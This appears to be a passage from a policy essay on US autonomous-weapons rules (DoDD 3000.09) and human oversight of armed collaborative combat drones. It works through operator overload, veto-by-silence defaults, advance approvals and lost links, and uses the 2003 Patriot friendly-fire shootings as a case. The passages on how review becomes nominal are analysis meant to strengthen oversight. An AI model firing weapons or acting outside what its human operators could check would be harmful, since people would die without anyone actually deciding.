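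The directive also requires weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that fit the operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or ask for more input. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and let the operator switch functions on and off. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many requests one operator may receive at once.

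Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. Horowitz (2025), who used to direct the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, calls such a requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive's text supports him, since it never uses the phrase "in the loop" and its review process exists partly so that officials can approve weapons that select their own targets.

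### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The central phrase has been in the directive since 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged and that it had been a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks. The directive does not appear to have changed in 2025 either. That September, the Defense Department gained a second official name, the Department of War.

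In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or remove the phrase about human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but as of December no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

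Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried update could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what protections there would be if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use their judgment.

Congress has also considered putting some of the policy into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision intended to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules on human judgment and responsibility as part of its defense bill. But according to NOTUS, the bill does not define human judgment, so it would leave open how much time or information an operator needs.

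### What the rules require of a CCA pilot

The U.S. Air Force does not appear to have published rules for firing weapons from CCAs, but the directive's general rules still apply. A pilot who authorizes or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders about when forces may fire). The service must also certify that the pilot's training covers what the weapon can and cannot do.

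These rules do not necessarily require the pilot to approve every shot. If the pilot selects each target or a particular enemy formation, the CCA is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A CCA that can select targets itself normally does need that review. One escorting a fighter might be an exception, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed aircraft against urgent attacks, provided that they fire only at "materiel" targets. An incoming missile would seem to qualify, but it is less clear whether the enemy jet that launched it would, since there is a person inside.

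Outsiders cannot easily find out which category the Air Force has in mind. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Changing the software could require a new review if the new algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. This could matter for CCAs, since the Fury has already switched between two companies' mission software in flight.

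The rules for a lost link have become less explicit. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft was not allowed to choose new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version omits that sentence. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon should have the same effect, because such a weapon may attack only what an operator has selected. But a drone approved to select its own targets could continue doing so after the link failed, within its limits of time and area, and the operator could not stop it.

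### Three requests in 30 seconds

Suppose drones A, B and C ask to fire at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. A proper check takes the operator 20 seconds. All three chances to fire end at 35 seconds, when the enemy aircraft will be close enough to shoot back. If the operator checks the requests in order:

| Drone | Request arrives | Check begins | Check ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 0 s | 20 s | In time |
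| B | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | 5 s too late |
| C | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | 25 s too late |

The operator has 35 seconds to do 60 seconds of checking. Dividing the 35 seconds equally among the requests would leave less than 12 seconds for each.

The table assumes that the operator has nothing else to do, as might be true aboard an E-7A. A fighter pilot who can spare only half their attention would need 40 seconds for each check and would miss even the first chance. With three operators, each checking one drone, A and B would be in time, but C would still be five seconds late, because extra operators can reduce the wait for a check but not the time the check takes.

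A better display could shorten the check by putting the IFF result, nearby friendly aircraft and current orders next to each request. If a proper check then took 11 seconds, one undistracted operator would finish all three in 33 seconds. This would be a real improvement if the display only saved the operator from searching for information, but much less useful if it shortened the check by showing a recommendation and a large "approve" button.

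### Queue, refuse, or approve together

Queuing preserves the operator's judgment for each attack that gets a check, but the drones miss some chances to fire. If software puts B first in the queue because it rates B's target as more dangerous, it has influenced which enemy the drones attack, even though a person approves the shot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Software that ranks requests for an overloaded pilot does nearly the same job.

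An operator who cannot check a request can refuse it, and designers can make refusal automatic if the operator doesn't answer. This protects friendly aircraft from a hasty approval. But refusal is not always safe, because if the request was to intercept a missile, that missile may then hit the crewed fighter.

Under the opposite default, silence counts as approval. With a 15-second veto window, A would fire at 15 seconds, B at 25 and C at 35. All three would fire in time, but each would do so before the operator could finish a 20-second check of its target, even though the operator would be on the loop throughout.

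Approving the three requests as a batch is reasonable if they concern the same enemy formation. The operator could start identifying the formation when A's request arrives, finish at 20 seconds and approve all three requests together. Waiting for C's request before starting would leave only 15 seconds. However, one of the targets might be a friendly jet with broken IFF flying home near the formation, and a single "approve all" button would hide the request that should be refused. The display should therefore separate any target whose identification, position or behavior differs from the rest.

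### Approval in advance

The pilot can also do the checking before the fight. For example, the pilot could allow the drones to attack any enemy fighter that enters a particular area during the next ten minutes, with no more than one missile each. The three drones could then attack such fighters without further approval.

This lets the pilot decide at a calmer time, but it also changes what the pilot is judging. Before takeoff, a pilot can decide that a certain type of aircraft is a legitimate target in a certain area, but can't know whether a damaged friendly jet will fly through that area eight minutes later. Under the directive, the order would also make the drones autonomous weapons, because it specifies a type of aircraft rather than a particular formation.

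Advance approval works best when the area is small, the time is short and friendly aircraft have been told to stay away. It also needs a dependable way to cancel. If the link fails three minutes into a ten-minute approval, nobody can cancel it for the remaining seven minutes, even if the situation changes. A drone could be programmed to cancel its approval when it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the radio.

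### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Supervision of fast automation can fail even with only one target, as it did with the US Army's Patriot air-defense system. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them and can fire missiles automatically or on an operator's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of March 22–23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three people.

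In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a board of inquiry's findings on the first shooting. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and descending when the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming toward them. They challenged it by IFF and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense.

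The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The software's criteria for recognizing such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

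The crew had only one target and three times as long as the operator in the example needs for a check. Thinking harder might not have helped them, because their screen showed the wrong identification and little to compare it with. But the board concluded that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting can provide new evidence, which is an argument for giving operators a "hold" command as well as "approve" and "refuse."

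In the second shooting, the system misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers into a ready state, apparently without intending to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the officer gave the final approval for the attack without realizing it. The 2023 directive addresses this kind of mistake with its requirement to show which actions the operator and the system will each perform.

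The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The board criticized IFF, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly flights, even rare mistakes are dangerous. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, 41 of its 50 alarms would have been false. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

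Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, where less can confuse a sensor than on a city street, but not in close combat on the ground. The comparison is fair, but Patriot's errors occurred in the air, where CCAs will also operate and friendly aircraft may greatly outnumber enemy ones.

### Limits in place of a check

The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, including the number of attacks. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require that a person supervise them effectively and have time to step in.

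In the example, a limit of one missile per drone would mean that a bad approval could release at most three missiles. A ten-minute limit would stop old permission from applying to a new situation, and a limit on area could keep the drones from firing along the routes friendly aircraft use to fly home. The area limit might have saved the Tornado, but a limit on target type would not have, because the software had classified it as a permitted target.

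These limits reduce the harm an unchecked attack can do, even when the operator is busy, but they don't give the operator more time to check the three requests. The requirement that the operator have time to step in is much harder to meet. If the operator has 15 seconds to veto an attack and needs 20 seconds to check it, the requirement would not be met even with one drone.

### Judgment before the battle

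Supporters of the US position reply that people can exercise judgment long before a weapon fires. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. People can also exercise it in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the appropriate level of judgment can vary with the situation. On this view, a commander who studies the area, chooses the weapon and writes the rules of engagement has made the important decisions, and the pilot's 20 seconds are only the last step.

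This is a good answer for some attacks. If the three drones are defending a ship in an area closed to all other traffic, the commander may know more about what will appear there than a pilot could learn in 20 seconds. In that case, requiring separate approvals could lead to deaths without improving any of the decisions.

The argument is less convincing if friendly aircraft share the airspace. The commander can decide in advance what counts as a target, but cannot know in advance who will be near it at the moment of firing or whether the order will still be appropriate. The Patriot crew followed rules of engagement that were based on human judgment, but those rules did not prevent a mistake that depended on one aircraft's broken equipment.

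### When approval is only nominal

Critics worry that a person can be present but decide nothing. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explained what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. An operator might meet this requirement by spending less than 12 seconds on each of the three requests, or by failing to stop them before a 15-second veto period ends, because the directive's wording doesn't clearly exclude either arrangement.

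Many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control." According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states supported it in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia, which develops the Ghost Bat, was not among them. British defense documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control." "Meaningful" sets a higher standard than "appropriate," since a rushed click is hard to call meaningful, but it doesn't specify whether an operator needs 12 seconds or 20 to decide.

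Nominal approval also affects who should be held responsible. The defense official quoted by NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. This rule is sensible if it also covers the people who decided how many armed drones to give one pilot. Otherwise, a pilot who had 35 seconds to do 60 seconds of work would be blamed for not finishing it.

An operator who has followed an enemy formation for five minutes may need only two seconds to approve an attack on it, because they have already done the checking. The time between request and approval is therefore a poor measure of judgment by itself, and the critics go too far if they assume that every quick approval was made without judgment.

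Researchers could measure it better in a simulator by including a friendly aircraft among the targets, displaying enough information for operators to recognize it, and counting how often they refuse the request. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though their gauges were correct, which is good reason to expect some wrong approvals. If operators reliably refuse the bad request when it comes alone but approve it when it comes with two others, the drones should have to send their requests one at a time.
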